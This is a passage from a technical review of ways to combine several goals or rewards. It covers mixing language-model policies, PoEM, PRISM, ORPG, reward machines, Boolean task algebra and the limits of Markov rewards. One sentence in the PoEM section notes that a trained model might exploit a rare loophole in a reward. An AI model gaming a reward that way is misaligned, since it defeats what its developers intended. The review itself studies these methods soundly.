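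Writing three responses at once increased the waiting time by 16% to 20% but roughly tripled the number of tokens the computer had to generate. A simple majority vote among the 17 responses improved accuracy by another 1.2 to 1.6 points over the correction, although its answers were 12 to 36 tokens longer.

The correction was less successful with specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness. At all three weightings, using 17 responses made the output slightly more harmless but less helpful. The weighted score fell at two weightings and did not clearly change at the third. The theory concerns the weighted reward minus the KL penalty and assumes exactly optimal specialists, so these results do not contradict it. Because the correction favours responses on which the specialists agree, it can lower the reward itself.

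Long responses are harder to correct because the decoder can choose only among responses it has already written. Suppose a response consists of N copies of the two-token example in a row. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of responses needed grows exponentially with N, roughly as e^(0.032N). For a response of 1,000 tokens, their formula implies that about ten million attempts would still leave an error of about ½, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. This holds for any way of choosing among the finished responses, even if the exact policy is known. In this artificial case, a decoder that looked one token ahead would solve the problem with little computation, but ordinary text has no such simple structure.

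### Specialists that are nearly optimal

Training never produces exactly optimal specialists. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that small errors in the specialists do not always remain small when the specialists are combined.

A numerical example of their proof has three possible responses. Specialist A gives the first a probability of 99% and the second a probability of one in a million, while specialist B reverses these two probabilities. Both give the third response a probability of 1%. With equal weights, the product of the two policies gives the third response a probability of 83%. If both specialists are exactly optimal, this is correct, because the third response is the best compromise.

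But suppose the optimal policies swap the two small probabilities, giving 1% to the other specialist's favourite and one in a million to the third response. The optimal policy for the combined goal would then choose each favourite about half the time and the third response about once in 200,000 times. Each specialist gives the third response too high a probability, but still gives it so rarely that it falls short of its own optimum by only 0.09β. The combination gives that response most of the time, so it falls short by 9.7β.

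As the small probabilities shrink, the specialists' shortfalls approach zero while the combination's grows without limit. No other way of combining the specialists avoids the problem, because the specialists are identical in both cases and only the rewards differ.

The shortfall stays small if the specialists are accurate on every response, including rare ones. Shi and colleagues prove a bound for the case where no response's log-probability is wrong by more than a fixed amount. In the example, the third response's probability is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Errors like this are hard to detect by testing a specialist on its own, because the specialist gives that response only 1% of the time.

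### Predicting what training would produce

In the methods so far, the user chooses the weights. But a developer may have a new reward function that does not come with any weights, and may want to know what training on it would do before paying for the training. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the result from specialists trained on other rewards. Their method works as follows:

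1. Collect several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and score them with the new reward function.
2. For each response, calculate φ_k = log( π_k / π_ref ) for every specialist k, which measures how much its training raised or lowered the probability of that response.
3. Subtract the average for each prompt from the scores and from the φ_k, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the optimal policy.
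4. Use linear regression to find the weights α_k that best predict the new scores from the φ_k.
5. Write responses token by token, using log π_ref + Σ α_k·φ_k as the score for each next token.

The second step relies on the one-decision formula. If a specialist is optimal for some reward, then β·φ_k equals that reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The regression can therefore approximate the new reward by adding up the specialists' reward functions. The developer does not need to know the rewards the specialists were trained on.

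Hamidieh and colleagues first tested rewards that were exact weighted sums of old ones, and trained a model on each to check the prediction. For three mixtures of correctness and brevity in maths, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. The best single specialist was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The predictions used the true weights rather than estimates.

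In a larger test, the researchers used 20 simple rewards for features such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary, and combined 2 to 16 at a time. The training method rescaled every reward, so each specialist moved about equally far from the reference model, but the specialists' changes partly cancelled out when averaged, which made the mixture too weak. After the researchers strengthened it to compensate, it achieved 83% to 100% of the reward gained by training. For nine of the combined rewards, they also repeated the training with a different random seed. The prediction and the second run had the same median error, although the second run was closer to the first on six of the nine.

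A model can earn the right amount of reward while behaving differently from the trained model. The predicted policy was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was for all 32 combined rewards when the specialists had learned from their own responses, but for only 13 when they had learned from fixed pairs of ranked responses. The predicted rewards were still good in the second case.

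The researchers then tried rewards that were not sums of old ones. They removed one specialist at a time and predicted its behaviour from the others. This can work because training seems to change models in fewer ways than the variety of rewards would suggest. In a group of ten specialists trained with different reward models (networks that score responses), nine specialists typically accounted for 88% of the variation in the tenth's φ, while their rewards accounted for only 50% of the variation in the tenth's reward.

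Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score to identify unreliable predictions in advance. The score is the share of the variation in the new reward that the regression explains on responses it was not fitted to. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Three of the 23 predictions with higher coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. "Higher" meant above 0.3 for two groups of specialists, but above the median for the group of ten, where every score was below 0.3. In another group, coverage was near zero but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain. The score is therefore useful for comparing new rewards within one group of specialists, but no single threshold works for every group.

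Strengthening the mixture did not fix the problem for the poorly covered rewards. High coverage can also be misleading if the new reward has a rare loophole. A trained model might exploit the loophole, but the regression cannot account for this if no sampled response does so.

The method also multiplies probabilities token by token, so Hamidieh and colleagues measured the effect of this for three combined rewards, each at two strengths. They estimated the exact product by reweighting complete responses by a quantity similar to ρ. The KL divergence between the token-by-token and exact versions ranged from 0.62 to 2.72 for responses of up to 96 tokens, but the reward hardly changed. In all six tests, the exact product was further from the trained model than the token-by-token version was. The exact formula describes the optimum, which a model trained for a limited time may not reach.

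One of the method's most practical uses is to replace a reward model that takes a lot of compute to run. Training a language model with an 8-billion-parameter reward model requires the reward model to score every response produced during training. The researchers instead predicted the resulting policy from specialists trained with five smaller reward models of the same family. The predicted policy earned as much reward as the trained one and was closer to it than the policy from a second training run. The specialists in most of these experiments had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers have not tested the method on large models or longer training.

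### Combining image models

Image generators called diffusion models have a similar gap between the simple mixture and the exact one. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network called a denoiser estimates the average clean image that could have produced the current noisy one. If developers train several copies for different rewards, it is natural to combine them by averaging their estimates. Hamidieh and colleagues derive the exact rule for weights that add up to 1:

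combined estimate = Σ α_k · (estimate of denoiser k) + σ² · ∇ log Z(x).

Here x is the noisy image and σ² is the variance of the noise. Z(x) measures how closely the models' distributions over possible clean images match, given x. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and lower otherwise. The last term moves the estimate in the direction that increases Z(x). The local decoder for text leaves out a similar quantity when it ignores the sum over later tokens.

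Suppose two models produce brightness values for a single pixel, both normally distributed with a mean of 0, but with variances of 1 and 3. The noise has a variance of 1. If the noisy value is 10, the first denoiser estimates 5 and the second 7.5, which gives an average of 6.25. The correction is −0.25, so the exact estimate is 6. If the two distributions differed only in their means, Z would be the same for every noisy value and averaging would be exact.

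The correction is hard to compute for real images, and Hamidieh and colleagues leave it out. They took 13 versions of Stable Diffusion trained for rewards such as colourfulness and sharpness, and tried to imitate one version by combining the others. The combinations reproduced changes such as stronger colours and blurred backgrounds. However, they fitted the weights separately at each denoising step to the outputs of the version they were imitating, so they have not shown that the effect can be predicted from a reward alone.

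### Mixing policies or training on all the rewards

Mixing models saves training when the weights on the goals change, and some researchers argue that it can also produce better results than training on the combined rewards. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up rewards before each update makes the goals compete over the same parameters, which may produce a compromise that does poorly on every goal.

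PRISM trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy for responses that fail on any reward. To combine them, it raises each positive policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by the negative policy's probability, also raised to a power. The policies share one network, so their goals can still compete within it. Each policy has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of inputs that selects its behaviour. The combined policy generates the responses used in training, so the individual policies learn as parts of a combination from the start.

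Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with two ways of combining rewards in training. GRPO here adds the rewards directly, while GDPO first puts them on a common scale. The table shows how a small model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, performed on two sets of science questions, which it had to answer correctly and in a required format.

| Method | ScienceQA: format | ScienceQA: correct | GPQA: format | GPQA: correct |
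|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.1% | 67.9% | 17.0% | 29.5% |
| GDPO | 80.4% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| PRISM | 95.3% | 69.9% | 81.3% | 33.0% |

PRISM led by 17.8 points overall, mostly because the model used the required format far more often. The improvement in correct answers was much smaller. The lead was also smaller with other models, at 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports 8.0 points, but the formula behind the other scores gives about 2.6.

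Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, instead train one model on all the rewards. They calculate a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest, and only then merge the gradients into one update. If two gradients are broadly compatible, the method reduces the influence of the larger one so that it does not dominate the other. If they conflict, the method removes the part of each that works against the other. When one goal has priority, the method changes only the gradient of the less important goal.

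Qwen3-4B, trained to be helpful and harmless, was tested on three sets of prompts. Its average helpfulness score was 5.59, compared with 5.17 for the best competing method, and its average harmlessness score was 6.90, compared with 6.46. The competing methods again included GRPO and GDPO. Most of the gain came from balancing compatible gradients rather than resolving conflicts, so conflict between goals may be only part of the reason that adding up rewards works poorly.

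In maths, where accuracy had priority over brevity, the model trained by Fang and colleagues answered 66.7% of questions correctly with an average of 2,554 tokens. One competing method used only 1,392 tokens but answered 59.3% correctly. The new model was more accurate than the original and gave shorter answers.

The two teams started from different models, so these results do not show whether it is better to mix policies or to train on all the rewards. Both approaches beat methods that merge the rewards into a single training signal before calculating the update. ORPG fixes the balance between goals during training, which took about 22 hours on eight H200 processors for maths. PRISM lets a user change the weights after training, but every token requires a separate calculation for each positive policy and another for the negative one.

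## Combining the goals first and planning afterwards

An agent can avoid the failures described in the previous sections by combining its goals first and then looking for the best behaviour for the combined goal, as the rat did when it reached all three cheeses. But the agent then has to keep track of more than it did for either goal alone, and it has to plan again whenever the combination changes. Someone also has to express the combined goal in a form the agent can plan with.

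### Remembering what is done

The rat starts in the middle of the corridor again, with a cheese five cells away at each end, but now it carries on after the first cheese because its goal is to eat both. The best walk takes 15 steps, five to one end and ten to the other. If the rat goes left first, it has to go right when it passes through the middle again. A rule that assigns one action to each position can't produce this walk, because it would send the rat the same way from the middle both times. Flipping a coin in every cell eventually gets the rat to both cheeses, but it takes 125 steps on average: 25 to reach one end and 10², or 100, to cross to the other.

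As in the picture with three cheeses, the rat's state has to include a record of what it has eaten. Here the record has four possible values (nothing, left, right or both), so the 11 cells become 44 states. Each additional cheese doubles the number of states. A room of 100 cells has 102,400 states with ten cheeses and more than 100 million with twenty.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this kind of memory. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and responds to events the agent can detect, such as reaching a cheese. After every step, the machine's current state and the latest events determine its next state and the reward.

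The machine for eating both cheeses needs three working states and a finish:

| Machine's state | At the left cheese | At the right cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing eaten | switch to "left eaten" | switch to "right eaten" |
| Left eaten | no change | finish, reward 1 |
| Right eaten | finish, reward 1 | no change |

The agent's policy depends on both the state of the environment, s, and the state of the machine, u. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the pairs (s, u) form the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every policy has the same reward as in the original task.

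Their own example is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to a second state. Reaching the office earns nothing in the first state, but in the second it earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

Goals that come with such machines are easy to combine. For the goal "A and B", a designer can run both machines side by side and give the reward when both have finished. Planning becomes harder, however, because the numbers of machine states multiply. Ten machines with two states each have 1,024 joint states, the same number as in the example with ten cheeses.

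Designers normally hide the reward function from a learning agent, which has to discover rewards by trial and error. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason for this, because a person had to program the rewards. An agent that can see the machine can learn more from each step. When the rat steps right with nothing eaten, it can also work out what the same step would have led to if it had already eaten the left cheese or the right one, and learn from all three cases.

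A reward machine has only finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. It can reward the rat for eating exactly three cheeses, using a state for each number eaten so far, but it can't reward the rat for visiting the two ends equally often over a walk of any length. More precisely, the machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe.

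### "And", "or" and "not"

Memory makes the combined task solvable, but the agent still has to find the solution. The Boolean Task Algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues removes most of this work for goals that concern only how a task ends. It treats a goal as a set of acceptable endings, and the agent learns to reach every possible ending, acceptable or not.

It stores what it learns as an extended action value, Q̄(s, g, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then heads for ending g, with a large penalty for finishing anywhere else. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that extended values combine as follows:

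- A and B: Q̄ = min( Q̄_A, Q̄_B )
- A or B: Q̄ = max( Q̄_A, Q̄_B )
- not A: Q̄ = Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

Here every ending is acceptable in the task "all", and no ending is acceptable in the task "none". To act, the agent looks for the ending and action with the highest combined value.

The rules are exact because the best way to reach a given ending is the same for every goal. Only the final reward differs between goals, so Q̄_A = G + r_A, where G is the reward collected on the way and r_A is the reward that goal A gives for that ending. The lower of G + r_A and G + r_B is G plus the lower of r_A and r_B, which is the value of the combined goal.

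Suppose an agent can pick up one of four objects. It receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for picking up an acceptable object, and −0.1 for picking up any other object.

| Object and distance | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square, 6 steps | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Blue circle, 2 steps | **1.8** | −0.3 | −0.3 | **1.8** | −0.3 |
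| Beige square, 3 steps | −0.4 | **1.7** | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Purple circle, 1 step | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | **1.9** |

The best choice for each goal is in bold. Ordinary values would give the agent only the 1.8 for "blue" and the 1.7 for "square", neither of which comes from the blue square. Averaging the two columns would also work here, but only because the blue square is fairly near. If it were 13 steps away, its average would be 0.7, and the agent would take the blue circle instead, which averages 0.75.

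Montague's equation holds for these extended values, which means that combining two goals and then solving the combined goal gives the same values as solving each goal separately and then combining the solutions. The equation requires tasks that share the same states and moves, actions whose results are certain, no discounting, and rewards that differ only at the endings.

The agent can then solve many goals after learning only a few tasks. In a grid of four rooms with one possible ending in each, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to reach either of the top two rooms and, separately, either of the left two. By combining these two tasks, it could solve all 16 possible goals, such as "top or left but not both". With 40 possible endings, seven base tasks were enough, whereas a method that could only compute "or" needed 40. Learning extended values took more experience per task than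 learning ordinary ones, but the amount needed grew at the same rate for both.

Combining goals with "and" still requires a single ending that satisfies both. For example, "blue and square" means reaching one blue square, rather than a blue circle and then a beige square. A designer can specify a tour of the cheeses by including in the ending which ones the rat has eaten, but each additional cheese then doubles the number of endings.

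### Two tasks are enough, unless chance is involved

Each row of the table contains only two different numbers, 2.1 apart. One is the object's value when it is acceptable and the other its value when it is not. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this holds for every task in the algebra. An agent therefore needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every ending is acceptable and one in which none is. For any other goal, it takes the values of the acceptable endings from the first task and those of the remaining endings from the second. Any other pair of tasks, such as "blue" and "not blue", also works if each ending is acceptable in exactly one of them.

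This makes most of the original base tasks redundant. It also means the algebra combines goals. To solve "blue and square", the agent finds the objects that belong to both sets and looks up values it has already computed by planning once for each ending.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that, in grids with 4, 8 and 16 endings, this version reached optimal behaviour with less training than the original and combined goals faster. In the video game with coloured shapes, it needed more training for each value function but less in total, because it had fewer to learn. The final scores were about the same.

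Planning for each ending separately fails when the results of actions depend on chance. The proof by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof is easy to follow with two endings. An acceptable ending gives a reward of 1 and an unacceptable one gives 0. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the table shows each action's average reward minus its cost.

| Action | Cost | Only ending 1 will do | Only ending 2 will do | Either will do |
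|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to ending 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to ending 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Go to one at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | **0.875** |

The random action is best when either ending will do, but it is never best for an agent that wants a particular ending. Extended values make it look even worse for such an agent, because they include a penalty for finishing in the wrong place.

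The construction has an action for every non-empty set of its n endings. The action for a set of k endings leads to each of them with equal probability and carries a penalty of 0.5/k². Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that each action is the only optimal one when exactly the endings in its set are acceptable, so the agent may need a different action for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 goals, or 1,023 actions with ten endings. They conclude that a method that picks the best of a small collection of old policies cannot be optimal in every such task.

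Their experiments suggest that typical cases are milder. They made the agent in the grids slip, or move in a random wrong direction, with a certain probability, and retrained it for each probability. They tested 682 goals in the largest grid. When slips were rare, both versions of the algebra came close to the best possible score. As the probability of a slip rose to 0.5, both fell below that score, and the original version fell further.

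Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors in the learned values build up when the original version combines those values several times in a row. The "not" operation is the most likely cause, since it uses three learned values at once. The difference between the versions disappeared in the video game, where the goals needed fewer operations.

### Skill machines

Reward machines handle order and the Boolean algebra handles conditions on how a task ends, but many instructions involve both. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated robot that has to go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. If the robot has already learned to reach buttons and cylinders, running one skill after the other may still fail, because either skill will cross a blue region that lies on the shortest path. With only three kinds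 of place, there are 256 logical conditions the robot might have to reach and another 256 it might have to maintain on the way, so learning a separate skill for each combination is impractical.

Recording broken constraints as part of the ending solves this. "At a button, having stayed out of blue" and "at a button, having crossed blue" then count as different endings, and the algebra can select the first. The method translates the instruction into a reward machine and plans over the machine's few states to decide which condition the robot should pursue in each. It then builds the required skill from the learned values. In the example, the robot pursues "button and no blue" and then "cylinder and no blue", without further training.

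Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the robot completes the task and respects its constraints if the results of its actions are certain and it can reach the places it needs, but they do not prove that it takes the best route. In each stage, the robot heads for the acceptable ending with the highest value, which may be the nearest button even if another button is closer to the cylinder. In tests on a grid, a video game and a simulated robot, its behaviour was close to optimal or better than competing methods, and ordinary reinforcement learning could improve it further where the route mattered.

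### Combined goals that no reward expresses

It is sometimes impossible to write the combined goal as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

Consider an agent that alternates between two states and has the same two actions in each. The designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. One such policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the only other one does the reverse. Suppose some reward function makes both policies optimal. Since the two policies disagree in every state, both actions must have the highest action value in each state. Taking action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, and so is taking action 2 in both, although the designer rejects these policies.

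Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A reward for every step to the left expresses "always go left", and similar rewards express the other three directions. But no Markov reward expresses the four goals joined by "or", because if left and up are equally good in every cell, alternating between them is as good as sticking to one. Expressing the combined goal requires the agent to remember which way it first went.

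Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for checking whether a set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward. The method computes the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for a reward under which the acceptable policies all earn the same and the others earn less, and reports if none exists.

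They applied the method to random sets of policies in small random environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

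A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. In the two-state example, one reward could count how often the agent takes action 1 and another how often it takes action 2, with a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of rewards of this kind that characterises it. But an agent with several rewards no longer has a single number to maximise.

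### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a single Markov reward is enough. They describe a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four come from the classical theory of utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
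- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Let u measure how good a history is, and put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. Then

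u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) · ( u(A) − u(B) ),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. An earlier step can therefore shrink a preference but never reverse it. The agent with two states violates this condition. After action 1 it should prefer action 2, and after action 2 it should prefer action 1.

Goals with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a courier wants the highest average pay while being at most 10 minutes late on average. Job A pays 6 and makes the courier 10 minutes late, while job B pays 10 and makes the courier 15 minutes late. The courier has to choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the courier gets the chosen job or job C, which pays nothing and is always on time. Choosing A gives an average pay of 3 and an average delay of 5 minutes, while choosing B gives an average pay of 5 and an average delay of 7.5 minutes. Both are within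 the limit, so the courier now prefers B.

Penalising variation also causes trouble. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which is better if the goal subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first number. As with the cheeses, adding that number to the state makes an ordinary reward sufficient. Abel and Ho point to recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses a similar record to handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

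Memory doesn't help with every violation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting incomparable or incommensurable goals. Some philosophers regard justice and mercy as incomparable, which would violate completeness. A rat that refuses even the slightest risk of a trap for any amount of cheese violates continuity, because it prefers going hungry to any gamble that includes the trap. The theorem doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether real goals are like this.

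### Goals that look different distances ahead

Even when each goal has a perfectly good reward, their combination may not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example about procrastination. Every day, a person either plays or works. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values for the two goals:

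| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. Playing today is worth 0.5, and working today is worth 0.3. Valued from today, playing tomorrow is worth only 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the original numbers and plays again. Someone who chooses the best plan anew each morning therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

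Pitis proves that avoiding this requires memory, however the goals are combined. He requires the combined preference to satisfy the classical conditions, stay the same from one day to the next, take every goal into account, and be indifferent whenever all the goals are. The classical conditions then imply that the combined value is a weighted sum.

If two plans are equally good for play but differ for work, delaying both by a day must multiply the strength of the combined preference between them by 0.9, the discount factor for work. If they differ only in play, the same delay must multiply it by 0.5. A single combined discount factor can't equal both 0.9 and 0.5. This conflict doesn't arise when the goals share a discount factor.

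With this remedy, the agent has to remember only one extra number for each goal, its current weight, rather than a full history of working and playing. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by that goal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. The weighted values are then 0.25 for play and 0.27 for work, so the person goes to work.

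The drawback is that the plan always follows the first day's preferences. This would be awkward if tastes changed or if a later generation inherited the plan, so Pitis suggests letting the early weights fade. In a version of the example where the person gradually comes to enjoy occasional play, slow fading leads to one day of play, 14 of work, and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 when the person follows those preferences permanently and 2.635 when the person decides afresh each day by that day's preferences.

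### One agent for many rewards

An agent whose goals are expected to change can also plan for many combinations in advance, using one policy trained with the goals' weights as part of its input. Changing the combined goal then only requires changing those weights. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) tests an efficient way to train such an agent on simulated robots.

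A robot's reward is often a weighted combination of separate measurements, such as speed, posture and effort. The robot stores each measurement, not just the total. When it later learns from a stored step, it can recalculate the reward with other weights to see how good the step would have been for a different goal. The robot always acts on its main goal. By default, half of the training examples use the main goal's weights. The rest use either those weights, each multiplied by a random factor between ¼ and 4, or the rewards of related tasks.

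The extra goals improved performance on the main one by about 10% across 23 standard control tasks, with no additional interaction with the environment. On nine tasks with camera images, the final score also rose by 10%. Simulated dogs that learned several tasks together needed less than half as many steps to reach the same level. The agent must receive the weights that apply to each example, since performance dropped sharply without them. It also needs a network large enough to represent many goals. The extra goals brought no improvement with a critic of 0.3 million parameters, but they helped with one of 2.5 million.

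Nauman and colleagues tested how well the agent could switch goals by having three trained robots run at a different speed, stand at a different height or use less effort, without further training. The average score on these goals was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for a robot trained only on the main goal. Practising all the goals directly gave a score close to 0.58 but took three times as many steps. Scores were lower for goals further from the main one, because the robot had less relevant experience to learn from.

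A standard multi-objective method that also trained on the other goals did slightly better on them but worse on the main goal. Two methods based on reusable predictions did much worse on both the main goal and the other goals after 500,000 steps, though one of them normally learns from far larger datasets. The other is a form of successor features.

In eight tasks with a simulated humanoid, individual alternative rewards changed performance by between −5% and +10%. They tended to help more when they were less correlated with the main reward and when their gradients conflicted with its gradients more often. ORPG, by contrast, improved a language model partly by removing conflicts between gradients. The results may differ because Nauman and colleagues tell the network which goal each example serves, so it can learn a separate behaviour for each goal instead of one compromise. Their evidence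 is a correlation, and they do not claim to have found the cause.
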